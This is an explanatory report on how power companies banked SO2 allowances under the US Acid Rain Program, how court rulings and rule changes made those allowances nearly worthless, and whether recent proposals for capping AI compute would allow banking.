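The 2002 row is partly calculated from the size of the bank at the start and end of the year and from emissions of 10.19 million tons, a figure from the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group. EPA also made small corrections after publishing some of these reports. The largest lowered the 2005 bank to 6.12 million allowances, so the later rows don't add up exactly.

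The switch to Phase II went smoothly. In 2000, EPA found that only six of 2,262 units lacked enough allowances, and together they were 54 allowances short.

Emissions from all the units that Phase II covered fell by 1.25 million tons in 2000, the year companies began using the bank. During Phase I, emissions from units not yet in the program had risen from about 6.6 million tons in 1995 to 7.6 million in 1999. From 2000, those units needed allowances too. In Texas, for example, emissions rose during Phase I and fell once the program applied there.

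In 2003 emissions rose unexpectedly by 400,000 tons, and companies covered the increase by using 400,000 more banked allowances than in 2002. Natural gas prices for power generation had risen by 55 percent, the summer was hot in much of the country, and nuclear plants ran less than the year before. Gas-fired generation fell by about 9 percent, while coal-fired generation rose by 2 percent and oil-fired by 25 percent. EPA found that coal units were emitting about as much per unit of fuel as before.

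In its reports for 2000 through 2004, EPA expected companies to keep depleting the bank. Companies stopped depleting it in 2006, when emissions fell by 830,000 tons. EPA attributed the drop to lower energy demand, less use of oil, and early preparation for the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten the limits in eastern states from 2010. In 2007 the units burned 3.6 percent more fuel but emitted about 450,000 tons less. EPA traced the whole decrease to coal units with scrubbers and thought preparation for the new rule was the main reason.

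### How many allowances companies used in 2000–2002

Companies used 2.96 million saved allowances in the first three years of Phase II, about a quarter of the bank, according to EPA's accounts. Ellerman and Montero put the total at 3.7 million in their introduction, but the yearly amounts they compare with their model add up to 3.21 million.

Nearly all of the difference between 3.21 and 2.96 million comes from 2002, for which they list 0.90 million instead of 0.65 million. Subtracting their own count of that year's new allowances, about 9.53 million, from emissions of 10.19 million tons leaves 0.66 million, which supports the lower number. The 0.90 million may be an early estimate or a mistake. The source of the 3.7 million is unclear, and EPA's figure is the one to use.

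### Slower than the model

Ellerman and Montero's model of ideal banking matched the growth of the bank well, but it predicted that companies would draw the bank down faster from 2000 than they did. The first column below assumes a discount rate of 4 percent and growth in counterfactual emissions of 0.65 percent a year. The second allows for the fall in real interest rates from about 4 percent in 2000 to 2.75 percent in 2002. Lower rates make it cheaper to hold allowances, so companies should use them more slowly. Figures are in millions.

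| Year | Predicted use | Predicted use, actual interest rates | Ellerman and Montero's observed use | EPA's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 2001 | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 2002 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Total | 4.79 | 4.35 | 3.21 | 2.96 |

Companies therefore used 1.83 million fewer allowances than the model first predicted. Lower interest rates account for 0.44 million of that.

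Another 0.89 million comes from the model's simplified cap, which assumes that EPA issued 9.39 million allowances every year, the average Ellerman and Montero expected for the decade. That adds up to 28.17 million over these three years, but EPA issued 29.06 million, partly because it gave out extra allowances in 2000 for early reductions. With more new allowances, companies could emit the same amount and use less of the bank.

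Comparing emissions avoids this problem. Adding 9.39 million back to the predicted use gives the emissions that the model implies.

| Year | Model's emissions, actual interest rates | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 11.10 | 11.20 |
| 2001 | 10.82 | 10.63 |
| 2002 | 10.60 | 10.19 |
| Total | 32.52 | 32.02 |

In 2000 companies emitted slightly more than the model implies, so they weren't holding back emissions that year. Over the three years together, they emitted half a million tons (about 1.5 percent) less than the model implies.

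The match is close because the model underestimates both what companies would have emitted without the program and how much they cut, and these two larger errors nearly cancel. Ellerman and Montero estimate that Phase I units avoided 16.1 million tons of emissions in 2000–2002. If those units supplied 83 percent of all abatement, the total was about 19.4 million tons, compared with about 16.5 million in the original model. Adding actual emissions puts counterfactual emissions at about 51.4 million tons, 2 million more than the model assumes, which the extra abatement more than offset.

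### Why companies held on to their allowances

Ellerman and Montero think the most likely explanation is that companies came to expect scarcer allowances. Their model points to this change in expectations, but nobody observed it directly. They suggest three possible causes for it.

One factor is that counterfactual emissions had been growing faster than early forecasts predicted. The effect on the bank depends on how much future growth companies expected. In the model, if emissions are simply higher than expected, companies use the bank faster because they need more allowances right away. If they expect faster growth, they use it more slowly because future allowances become more valuable.

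A modest change in expected growth is enough to explain the slower use of the bank. Suppose companies start 2000 with 11.6 million saved allowances and discount the future at 4 percent. In the model, if they expect growth of 0.65 percent, they use about 1.7 million in the first year and empty the bank in 2011. If they expect 1.25 percent, the top of the range in early forecasts, they use about 1.2 million in the first year and the bank lasts until 2014.

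Expensive natural gas is another possible cause. Gas prices were high in the summer of 2000 and rose much further during California's electricity crisis that winter. If utilities expected gas to stay expensive, they had reason to save allowances for the extra coal they would burn later. But expensive gas also makes utilities burn more coal immediately, which uses up allowances faster, as happened in 2003. High gas prices therefore slow the use of the bank only if companies expect them to last.

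The last suggestion is that companies expected a tighter cap. Members of Congress had proposed cutting the cap by about two-thirds, and George W. Bush expressed sympathy for this during the 2000 presidential campaign. Some of the proposals would have restricted carrying old allowances into the new program. Ellerman and Montero argue that companies could still reasonably expect Congress to allow carryover, because restricting it would lead companies to rush to use their saved allowances before the old cap ended, and emissions would rise.

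Allowance prices offer some evidence on these explanations. If companies were saving allowances because they expected scarcity, the price should have risen. It rose at first, from $130–$155 in 2000 to an average of $185 in 2001. But EPA reports that the price ended 2003 at around $215, about 63 percent higher than a year earlier, so it must have fallen to about $132 by the end of 2002. Companies used the fewest saved allowances in 2002, and emissions were furthest below the model that year. The falling price suggests that companies needed fewer allowances, perhaps because low-sulfur coal was cheap. Expected scarcity is a plausible explanation for 2001 but a weak one for 2002.

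### What kept the use gradual

Title IV set no limit on how many saved allowances companies could use in a year. In 2000 they had 21.58 million allowances available and used only 11.20 million. Based on the model's estimate of counterfactual emissions, they could have stopped all abatement in January 2000 and still covered all their emissions that year. Continuing without abatement in 2001 would have emptied the bank before the end of that year.

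Utilities would then have had to cut emissions by about 7 million tons a year all at once. On Ellerman and Montero's cost figures, marginal abatement cost would have risen from zero to more than $180 a ton. Anyone who foresaw this would have bought allowances in 2000 to hold, which would have raised the price and given utilities good reason to keep cutting.

The price has this effect only if companies can foresee the shortage and save allowances for it. Phase II utilities could do both, because Congress had published the caps a decade earlier and saved allowances did not expire. Even a utility that never traded would have faced the same choice, since using a saved allowance in 2000 meant making an expensive cut later.

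Past investments also helped keep emissions down, since running an existing scrubber was still cheaper than using an allowance. At Phase I units, scrubbers removed 1.80 million tons in 1999 and 1.94 million in 2000. Abatement from low-sulfur coal at the same units rose even more, from 2.74 to 3.38 million tons. The owners of these units held many saved allowances and could have let emissions rise to use them up quickly.

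Local air quality limits would also have kept some plants from returning to uncontrolled emissions. The limits probably mattered less than the price, since they applied regardless of the program and many plants had emitted far more before 1995.

### Earlier cuts and later emissions

Banking let companies emit 5.4 million tons more in 2000–2005 than the new allowances issued for those years would have permitted. In exchange, it lowered Phase I emissions by up to 11.6 million tons. That is an upper limit because companies might not have used every Phase I allowance even if unused ones had expired. Cheap western coal, for example, would have reduced emissions anyway.

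The table compares average annual emissions, in millions of tons, from all units that Phase II covered. These units emitted 15.7 million tons in 1990. The last column assumes that companies would have used every allowance in the year EPA issued it.

| Period | Actual emissions | Change since 1990 | Highest emissions without banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 12.6 | −20% | 14.9 (−5%) |
| 2003–2005 | 10.4 | −34% | 9.5 (−39%) |

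Banking therefore brought much of the improvement forward to the 1990s and held emissions somewhat higher in the following decade. On average, companies used allowances about five and a half years after saving them. If a ton of sulfur dioxide does the same harm whenever a plant emits it, people gained by being exposed later. They also gained because companies had left 6.84 million allowances unused by the end of 2007, although they could still use them later.

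Companies' use of the bank mattered more for public health than for their own costs. EPA cites a 2005 study that estimated the program's benefits in 2010 at $122 billion a year and its costs at about $3 billion. These totals include the program's limits on nitrogen oxides, but the gap is so large that the harm from a ton of sulfur dioxide must be many times the $130 to $220 that an allowance cost in 2000–2003. Companies had no reason to consider this harm when deciding whether to use or keep an allowance.

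In Toyama's simulation, carrying allowances into Phase II avoided $0.92 billion of damage. But the simulation ends in 2003, before companies had used all of their saved allowances, so it leaves out some of the harm that banking postponed.

### Did deposition rise again?

There is no sign that using the bank undid the earlier improvement in acid rain. EPA tracks wet sulfate deposition, the sulfate that reaches the ground in rain and snow. It compares three-year averages because the amount varies with the weather. The changes below are relative to the 1989–1991 average.

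| Period | Northeast | Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | −36% | −32% |
| 2004–2006 | −35% | −33% |
| 2005–2007 | −35% | −33% |

By 2003–2005, deposition had fallen about as much as emissions from units in the program, which were down 34 percent. If companies had used most of the bank within two or three years, deposition would probably have risen for a while. But these figures can't isolate the effect of banking, because power plants produced only about two-thirds of the country's sulfur dioxide, and other sources such as smelters were also cutting their emissions.

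Deposition also didn't follow emissions exactly. Units in the program emitted 13 percent less in 2007 than in 2005, but the three-year averages for deposition barely changed. These averages overlap, which hides recent changes. EPA also acknowledged that air quality and ecosystems had not improved fully in line with the cuts, and suggested that other pollution sources, soil types and atmospheric chemistry might explain the difference.

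### Moving emissions in time and in place

An allowance can move emissions from one year to another, from one plant to another, or both. A utility in Ohio that emits 1,000 fewer tons in 1997 and 1,000 more in 2002 has changed only the timing. If it instead buys 1,000 newly issued allowances from a western utility in 2002, the emissions move east, where more people live downwind. This shift can do harm even if total emissions stay the same every year.

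Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated how trading affected health damage in 2002 by changing where emissions occurred. They compared actual emissions with a case without trading, in which each unit emitted at a rate matching its own 2002 allocation plus whatever it drew from its own bank. They estimated that health damage was $2.4 billion higher with trading, in 2000 dollars. They attributed this to allowances moving from units west of the Mississippi to eastern units whose pollution exposed more people.

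Banking can't explain most of this difference, because both cases include each unit's use of saved allowances. Total emissions were also the same in both, according to NBER's *The Cap-and-Trade Sulfur Dioxide Allowances Market Experiment* (2016), a summary of related work by the same economists. The comparison doesn't fully separate banking from trading, because some units had bought their banked allowances from other companies. It counts those purchases as banking, even though they also moved emissions between places.

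Chan and colleagues also compared the program with a uniform emission standard for 761 coal units that would have produced the same total emissions in 2002. Compliance cost $200 million less under the program, and health damage was $170 million lower, both in 1995 dollars. Whether trading harmed health therefore depends on what Congress would have done instead. Fewer people would have been exposed if each plant had been given a fixed limit equal to its allowances, but a uniform standard would have been slightly worse for health than trading.

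EPA had earlier found no significant shift in where emissions occurred between 1990 and 2001, with the largest cuts in the Midwest. By 2000, emissions had fallen 45 percent in Ohio and 42 percent in Indiana. This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, because EPA was comparing emissions with 1990 levels, and an eastern state's emissions can fall by nearly half from those levels and still be higher than they would have been without trading.

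Allowances had also moved between regions in Phase I, though most stayed where they started. According to GAO's *Acid Rain* (2000), utilities in 11 midwestern states used 13.9 million allowances from 1995 through 1998, of which 2.7 million came from other states. Only about 538,000 came from six northeastern and mid-Atlantic states, where people worried most that trading would bring more pollution from the Midwest.

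## What happened to the bank when the rules changed?

The saved allowances lost almost all their value, and the bank then grew to more than five times its size at the end of Phase I. Prices passed $1,200 in 2005, when companies expected to need their saved allowances under a much tighter cap. A court struck down EPA's plan for that cap in 2008, and the rule that replaced it does not accept Acid Rain allowances. Power plants now emit far less than the original cap permits, so unused allowances pile up. Companies carried about 65 million of them into 2021, and EPA received no bids when it offered another 250,000 at auction in March 2026.

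### A cap that EPA could not lower

By the late 1990s there was strong evidence that fine particles formed from sulfur dioxide harm human health, which justified much deeper cuts. But Congress had written the number of allowances into the law. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, point out that the allowance price showed regulators the marginal cost of abatement at any moment, yet EPA had no authority to tighten the cap in response.

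In early 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress to tighten the cap on sulfur dioxide emissions. His Clear Skies bill died in committee in March 2005. Allowance prices had not reacted to the proposal, so traders probably never expected it to pass.

EPA meanwhile turned to a different part of the Clean Air Act, which requires each state to prevent emissions that interfere with air quality in other states. In May 2005 it issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, published as *Rule To Reduce Interstate Transport of Fine Particulate Matter and Ozone* (2005). The rule covered 28 states and the District of Columbia and would limit sulfur dioxide in two phases, starting in 2010 and 2015. EPA aimed to cut emissions to 70 percent below their 2003 level.

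EPA planned to do this with the existing allowances. States could join a trading program in which power companies would hand over more than one Acid Rain allowance for each ton they emitted. Schmalensee and Stavins describe the requirement as two extra allowances per ton, which cuts the effective cap by two-thirds. This probably describes the second phase, since a third of the 8.95 million ton cap is about 3 million tons, close to 70 percent below the 10.6 million tons emitted in 2003. Companies could also save allowances for the new program.

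### Why the treatment of old allowances matters

Suppose a tighter cap will take effect in five years, and avoiding a ton of sulfur dioxide will then cost $1,000. At a 4 percent discount rate, that $1,000 is worth $822 today. The value of saving an allowance until then depends on how much of a ton it will cover.

| An old allowance will cover | Value today of saving it |
|---|---|
| A full ton | $822 |
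| A third of a ton | $274 |
| Nothing | $0 |

If an allowance saved today will still cover a full ton under the new cap, a company that can avoid a ton now for $300 should do so and keep the allowance. Companies therefore cut emissions before the new cap begins, the bank grows, and the allowance price rises. The effect is weaker if a saved allowance will cover only part of a ton.

If old allowances will be void, companies instead have an incentive to sell every allowance or use it before the deadline, by burning cheaper coal or switching off scrubbers. Emissions then rise just before the tighter cap takes effect. If there are more allowances than companies can use in time, the price falls toward zero.

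Usually nobody knows how much of the bank will carry over under the new rules. If companies think full carry-over and no carry-over are equally likely, saving an allowance is worth $411. News that settles the question can move the price by hundreds of dollars in a day, even though nothing has changed at any power plant.

### Prices from 2004 to 2026

The table shows EPA's auction prices for allowances that buyers could use immediately. The figures for 2004, 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2012 come from Schmalensee and Stavins, and the rest from EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2006) and its pages for 2010, 2011, 2014, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

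| Auction | Clearing price | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $273 | EPA has proposed a tighter cap |
| 2005 | $703 | Final interstate rule two months away |
| 2006 | $860 | Rule issued, legal challenge expected |
| 2008 | $390 | Court ruling four months away |
| 2009 | $70 | Rule in force until EPA replaces it |
| 2010 | $36.20 | Replacement not yet proposed |
| 2011 | $2.00 | Replacement proposed |
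| 2012 | $0.56 | Replacement issued but on hold |
| 2014 | $0.35 | Replacement not yet in effect |
| 2023 | $0.04 | Replacement in effect |
| 2024 | $0.02 | Same |
| 2025 | $0.01 | Same |
| 2026 | No bids | Same |

### Prices rose at once and emissions fell later

Allowances cost about $215 at the end of 2003, just before EPA proposed the tighter cap. The price then rose, as one would expect if companies could carry allowances into a stricter program.

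Emissions took longer to respond. Companies kept drawing on the bank in 2004 and 2005, even though allowances were becoming much more valuable, and began adding to it again only in 2006. New scrubbers take years to build, so this delay makes sense. EPA had counted on early cuts, describing the trading program in its 2005 rule as achieving significant reductions before the deadlines "by design".

The price spike also had causes other than the rule. In May 2005 track failures disrupted both railroads that carried Powder River Basin coal to the Midwest, and by December the basin's low-sulfur coal cost three times as much as a year earlier. Some power companies switched to higher-sulfur eastern coal and needed more allowances. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita damaged natural gas production that autumn. Schmalensee and Stavins add that tax rules and utility regulation kept many allowances off the market,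 which increased the effect of these shocks on the price.

Prices fell from their peak as quickly as they had risen. Gas production recovered, and EPA announced that it would re-examine the rule. Traders also realized that companies would probably have enough allowances and scrubbers to comply with the rule. The expected cap and the coal and gas shortages overlapped, so it is hard to say how much of the spike came from the cap and how much from the shortages.

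### The court rulings of 2008

A single day in July 2008 shows much more clearly what the expected cap was worth. North Carolina, other states and several utilities had sued EPA. The states argued that unlimited trading across state lines conflicted with each state's duty to prevent pollution that harms its neighbors, because a plant could buy allowances from a distant state and keep emitting.

On July 11 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the entire rule. In its opinion on rehearing, *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the court said it had found "more than several fatal flaws" in the rule. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *North Carolina v. EPA*, one flaw was that EPA had not tied each state's cuts to that state's own contribution to pollution downwind. Another was that EPA had based the sulfur dioxide cuts on Acid Rain allowances, "tampering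 unlawfully" with the older program.

The court also held that "no statute confers authority on EPA to terminate or limit Title IV allowances", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's *The DC Circuit Doesn't Care for CAIR* (2008).

The court's ruling protected allowances from EPA's interference, but it also cut their price from $315 to $115 that day. The $200 difference is roughly what traders had been paying for the chance to use allowances under a stricter cap. The new price was close to the price at the end of 2002, before EPA proposed the rule. Companies had banked 6.84 million allowances at the end of 2007, and a bank of that size would have lost about $1.4 billion in value.

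In December the court let the rule stay in force while EPA wrote a replacement, but the price didn't recover. The replacement clearly could not allow unlimited trading between states, and at the next auction allowances sold for $70.

### A replacement with its own allowances

EPA proposed the replacement in July 2010 and finalized it a year later. The Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, published as EPA's *Federal Implementation Plans* (2011), applies to power plants in 27 states. Only some of these states have sulfur dioxide limits; they are divided into two groups, and plants can trade only within their own group. Each state also has its own emissions limit, with penalties if its plants together exceed it.

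EPA created new allowances for each group. Companies cannot use Acid Rain allowances to comply, because each program's allowances are valid only in that program, as EPA's *Program Compliance* (2021) explains. EPA had planned to start the new program in 2012, but the D.C. Circuit put the rule on hold and kept the older one in force, so the program did not begin until 2015.

Schmalensee and Stavins think the switch to this rule ended the sulfur dioxide market. States with their own strict limits had to cut emissions inside their borders, and buying Acid Rain allowances from elsewhere no longer helped. In March 2012, allowances for immediate use sold for 56 cents and those for use seven years later for 12 cents.

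But most of the fall in price came before EPA proposed the replacement. In March 2010, four months before the proposal, allowances cost $36.20, about 3 percent of their peak price. Over the next year the price dropped to $2, a large fall in percentage terms but only $34 per allowance. Traders may have guessed since 2008 that EPA would exclude old allowances, so comparing prices before and after the proposal doesn't fully separate the effect of EPA's decision from the effect of the court's.

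### Did companies rush to use their allowances?

*The Mixed History of EPA Management of Banked Emissions Allowances* (Resources for the Future, 2010) summarizes a paper by Arthur Fraas and Nathan Richardson on EPA's record of replacing one trading program with another. Fraas and Richardson warned that excluding old allowances could raise emissions, because companies might "use up or dump" allowances that were about to lose their value.

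Total emissions show no such rush. They fell from 8.93 million tons in 2007 to 5.1 million in 2010. Utilities had built scrubbers to prepare for the tighter cap, and these stayed in place after the court ruling. The recession also reduced demand for electricity, and natural gas became much cheaper after 2008, so utilities burned less coal.

The allowance price can't have kept emissions so low. In the 1990s, running an existing scrubber cost about $65 per ton removed. In March 2011 allowances cost $2, so even a plant that needed three per ton would have paid only $6 to emit a ton. An owner who looked only at allowance costs would have switched the scrubber off. Other limits, including state rules and individual plants' permits, must have stopped many owners from doing so. Some also had to prepare for the new state limits.

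This makes the period a poor test of the warning. Some companies may have emitted more than they would have if EPA had promised to honor their allowances, but cheap gas, the recession and stricter rules were also pushing emissions down. Companies also had little to gain by dumping allowances once nearly all of them had more than they needed.

### Did EPA mishandle the transition?

Fraas and Richardson thought EPA was making a mistake by excluding a large number of old allowances. In their view, companies had cut emissions early on the understanding that saved allowances would keep their value, and EPA had usually respected this when it changed programs. They believed the exclusion went against that practice and would make companies less willing to save allowances in future programs, leading to fewer early cuts. They concluded from the earlier changes that regulators can manage such transitions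 if they respect companies' expectations.

Power Magazine reports that, according to the same analysis, rule changes erased about $3 billion of the value of utilities' sulfur dioxide allowances. Such an estimate depends heavily on the starting date. The 6.84 million allowances in the bank at the end of 2007 were worth about $2.7 billion at the March 2008 auction price and $0.8 billion on the evening of July 11. Much of the lost value existed only because EPA had planned to tighten the cap, and companies had not paid for that value when they saved the allowances in the 1990s.

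Some holders made large profits from the rule changes. A utility that bought an allowance for $130 at the 1995 auction and sold it ten years later at the auction price of $703 earned about 18 percent a year before inflation, but it would have lost nearly all of the $130 if it had kept the allowance until 2012.

Schmalensee and Stavins put more of the blame on Congress and the courts. Congress had given EPA no way to tighten the Acid Rain cap, so the agency used another part of the law, which the court ruled did not permit unlimited trading between states. They still see lasting damage, because a government that creates a market can also destroy it, perhaps without meaning to, and investors may have less confidence in the next one.

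EPA also had a good reason to exclude the old allowances. The court had insisted that each state deal with its own contribution to pollution downwind, and a plant with a large stock of saved allowances could have used them to avoid cutting emissions. The allowances saved by the end of 2007 alone could have covered 16 months of the whole industry's emissions at the 2010 rate. Fraas and Richardson acknowledge this conflict between the cost savings from banking and certainty about emissions.

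EPA might have been able to accept a limited number of old allowances, or to exchange several old ones for one new one. The court might not have allowed either, because it had already objected to basing a new program on Acid Rain allowances. EPA therefore probably had less freedom than its critics suggest. Its larger mistake may have been the 2005 rule, which encouraged companies to pay hundreds of dollars per allowance based on a trading program that EPA had no authority to create.

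### What it means that an allowance is not property

The law calls an allowance a "limited authorization to emit", a phrase EPA (2020) still uses in a guide to its trading programs. The law also says that an allowance is not a property right, so a company has little basis for demanding compensation when its allowances lose value.

EPA never canceled the saved allowances, and under the 2008 ruling it could not have done so without new authority from Congress. An allowance issued in 1995 still covers a ton of sulfur dioxide under the Acid Rain Program. EPA made these allowances nearly worthless by adding stricter requirements that companies couldn't use them to meet.

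Fraas and Richardson agree that allowances carry only some of the rights of ordinary property. But their main objection concerns incentives, and it holds whether or not anyone is owed compensation. If companies in 1995 had seen a 5 percent chance each year that their allowances would become worthless, they should have discounted the value of a saved allowance at about 9 percent a year instead of 4 percent. In Ellerman and Montero's model, the higher rate reduces the ideal bank at the end of 1999 from 11.4 million to 7.2 million allowances, which would have raised Phase I emissions by about 4 million tons.

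A regulator can also limit a bank under rules that companies know in advance. EPA does this in a newer nitrogen oxides program, which covered ten states in 2024. Every year it trims the bank to 21 percent of the states' combined emissions budgets. For 2024, EPA (2024) set a target of 12,605 tons and expected companies to hold about 38,545 saved allowances, so it would remove about two-thirds of them. This prevents a large surplus, but it also gives companies less reason to cut emissions early. EPA could not apply the same method to Acid Rain allowances without new authority from Congress.

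### How the bank reached 65 million

Since 2010, EPA has issued 8.95 million allowances a year regardless of how much power plants emit. The bank grows whenever emissions are below that level, and the program does not limit its growth.

EPA reports these accounts for 2020:

| | Millions of allowances |
|---|---|
| Saved from earlier years | Nearly 57 |
| Issued for 2020 | 9 |
| Available | About 66 |
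| Used for 2020 emissions | 0.775 |
| Carried into 2021 | About 65 |

Power plants in the program emitted 778,120 tons that year. At that rate, the saved allowances would last more than 80 years even if EPA issued no more, and each year's new allowances would cover more than 11 years of emissions.

The bank grew by about 58 million allowances between the end of 2007 and the end of 2020. It would have grown more, but the 2005 rule stayed in force for several years after 2010 and required companies to surrender extra allowances for some of their emissions.

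An allowance saved in 2020 was worth almost nothing, unlike those that companies saved for Phase II, so nobody would have cut emissions to get one. Most of the current bank exists because plants now emit less, for other reasons, than the number of allowances Congress fixed in 1990 permits.

EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) gives emissions of 852,000 tons for 2022, 10 percent less than in 2021 and 93 percent less than in 1995. This implies that the bank reached about 81 million allowances by the end of 2022. If emissions then stayed below a million tons a year, the bank passed 100 million by the end of 2025. These bank totals are estimates, not EPA counts, but the error should be modest because the number of new allowances is fixed and emissions are now so small.

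Every facility in the program had enough allowances to cover its 2022 emissions, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023). Full compliance is less of an achievement now that allowances cost a few cents rather than hundreds of dollars.

The replacement program has also built up a surplus. In 2020, plants in its first sulfur dioxide group emitted 432,224 tons and had more than 6.3 million allowances available. Plants in the second group emitted 64,688 tons and had over 3 million. Acid Rain allowances would therefore probably be worth little today even if EPA had accepted them in the new program. Their owners mainly lost the chance to use or sell them in the new program's early years, before the surplus built up.

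### Auctions with no buyers

EPA must still hold an auction every year. The law requires the agency to set aside 2.8 percent of allowances for the auction, and it cannot set a minimum price, according to its guide for bidders (EPA 2026). The auctions are meant to show buyers and sellers what allowances are worth and to supply new plants that receive none for free.

At the 2006 auction, 22 bidders competed for the 125,000 allowances available for immediate use, and the highest bid was $1,700 per allowance. In 2023, the only two bidders bought 73,000. In 2025, the only bidder, listed as J. M., paid a cent each, or $2,500 in total, for 125,000 allowances usable immediately and another 125,000 usable from 2032. Nobody bid for either kind at the auction on March 31, 2026, so it produced no price.

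A new plant emitting 1,000 tons a year would have paid about $860,000 for a year's allowances at the 2006 clearing price and $10 at the 2025 price.

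## What compute allowances have been proposed for AI, and do they allow banking?

No government appears to ration AI computing power with allowances today. Several writers have proposed this or something similar since 2023, but only *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would expressly let companies save unused allowances. Some of the other proposals would issue permits or set yearly budgets, but they have no rule for what goes unused. The rest would limit individual models or how a company divides its computing power, so companies would have nothing to save.

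Training is building an AI model by adjusting it to large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. The amount of computing someone has used, or "compute", is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

Training a leading model takes close to 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to Bornstein and Bedi. They estimate that an average query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. At 2.5 billion queries a day, OpenAI would use roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs a year on inference, so a limit on training alone could leave out about half of the computing behind a popular model.

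### Thresholds already in law

Governments use FLOP counts only to decide which developers have extra duties. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The provider must then evaluate the model, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A developer that meets its duties can train any number of models above these thresholds, and staying below them earns no credit for later use.

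*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three advantages of using training compute as a regulatory measure: regulators can measure it fairly reliably, can estimate it before a model exists, and may be able to verify it with the companies that run the data centers. A permit system would need all three. The report also warns that algorithms improve so quickly that any compute threshold may need frequent updating. *LLM Harms* (late 2025) describes cap-and-trade for FLOPs as an idea that still needs pilots.

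Several startups and exchanges want to let companies trade future computing capacity at a price set in advance, according to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*. These contracts would help data center owners plan, but unlike allowances, they would not limit how much compute anyone uses.

### What a lab could carry forward

Suppose an AI lab stays within its limit in 2027 with room to spare. What it gains in 2028 depends on the kind of limit:

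| Rule | What the lab does in 2027 | Its limit in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 units of compute a year | Uses 70 | 130 units with banking, 100 without |
| At most 100 units for any one model | Uses 70 for its largest model | Still 100 per model |
| At least 70 percent of compute for customers | Gives them 80 percent | Still at least 70 percent |
| Permits to build 100 chips a year | Builds 70 | 130 new chips if unused permits stay valid, 100 if not |

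### Yearly budgets

Bornstein and Bedi want to cut AI's electricity use and help smaller companies compete. Under their plan, a governing body would give each large AI company free allowances every year for the power it uses on inference. They would exempt training because they think capping it would be unrealistic and would harm research. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for future years, and the plan sets no expiry date or maximum for saved allowances. Bornstein and Bedi don't discuss borrowing.

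They give the example of ten one-megawatt allowances. A megawatt measures how fast a company uses electricity, so a bankable allowance would have to cover one megawatt for a fixed period, such as a year. A saved allowance would also cover more computing later, because newer chips do more with the same power.

The number of allowances depends on how much computing a company does:

allowances = FLOPs used × benchmark power per FLOP × adjustment factor

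A company that needs less power per FLOP than the benchmark has allowances left over, but the total number of allowances has no fixed limit. If the industry's computing doubles and the benchmark falls by 10 percent, the total rises by 80 percent. The Acid Rain Program avoided this growth by using a fixed baseline.

The formula could also cancel out some kinds of saving. Suppose a company normally does 100 units of computing a year, both it and the benchmark use 0.9 units of power for each, and allocations follow a simple average of the previous two years' computing. If the company does only 90 units this year, it can save 9 allowances. Its lower use then reduces its allocation by 4.5 in each of the next two years, so it ends up with nothing extra. If it instead does the same work with less power, it keeps the whole saving. The plan therefore rewards companies for becoming more efficient but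 may not reward them for using AI less. (Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year average as an example, but the EU version also has a 15 percent adjustment rule, which this calculation leaves out.)

To show that their system reduces computing, they model a company that chooses how many FLOPs to use, x, and how many to sell, y. More computing improves performance, but by less and less, and each FLOP costs a to run. The company can sell unused room, or buy more, at a price of b per FLOP. It maximizes

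−1/xᵏ − a·x + b·y, where x + y can't exceed its allowance

Here k controls how quickly performance improves with more computing. The best choice is

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Without the trading system, b disappears from the formula. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the system and 7.1 with it. Each FLOP costs more with the system because using it means giving up the chance to sell the allowance.

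The result depends only on the allowance price, which is an input to the model, and not on the company's own allowance. If the governing body issued more allowances than companies wanted, the price would fall toward zero and so would the reduction in computing.

The model also covers only one year, and Bornstein and Bedi say this is why they leave out banking. A company in the model sells every spare allowance because it has no later year to save for. Their proof therefore can't show how many allowances companies would save, or how much extra computing they would do when they used the saved allowances.

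*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes capping training instead. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total compute for them "within a given period". Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of compute.

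Christoph doesn't say how long the period is or what happens to permits left over at the end of it. If developers could save them, the risk ratings would make their value uncertain. A lab with 120 saved permits could train with 150 units of compute if it needed 0.8 permits per unit, but with only 80 units if a worse rating raised the requirement to 1.5. This uncertainty could be useful because it would give a lab a reason to maintain its safeguards for as long as it held permits.

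A writer on Substack, felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would limit all the compute that a company spends on research and development. By one estimate for a single lab, final training runs account for only about a tenth of that compute, and most improvements in algorithms come from the rest. The proposal has three parts:

- a yearly cap on each company's research compute
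- a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap
- a separate limit on any single training run

Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely. The post has no rule for carrying unused compute into the next year, and banking would be hard to reconcile with its purpose of limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. If banking were allowed, a company with an annual cap of 100 units that used 60 in each of two years could use 180 in the third. The limit on single runs would stop it from putting all 180 into one model, but it could still run nearly twice as many experiments as the cap was meant to allow.

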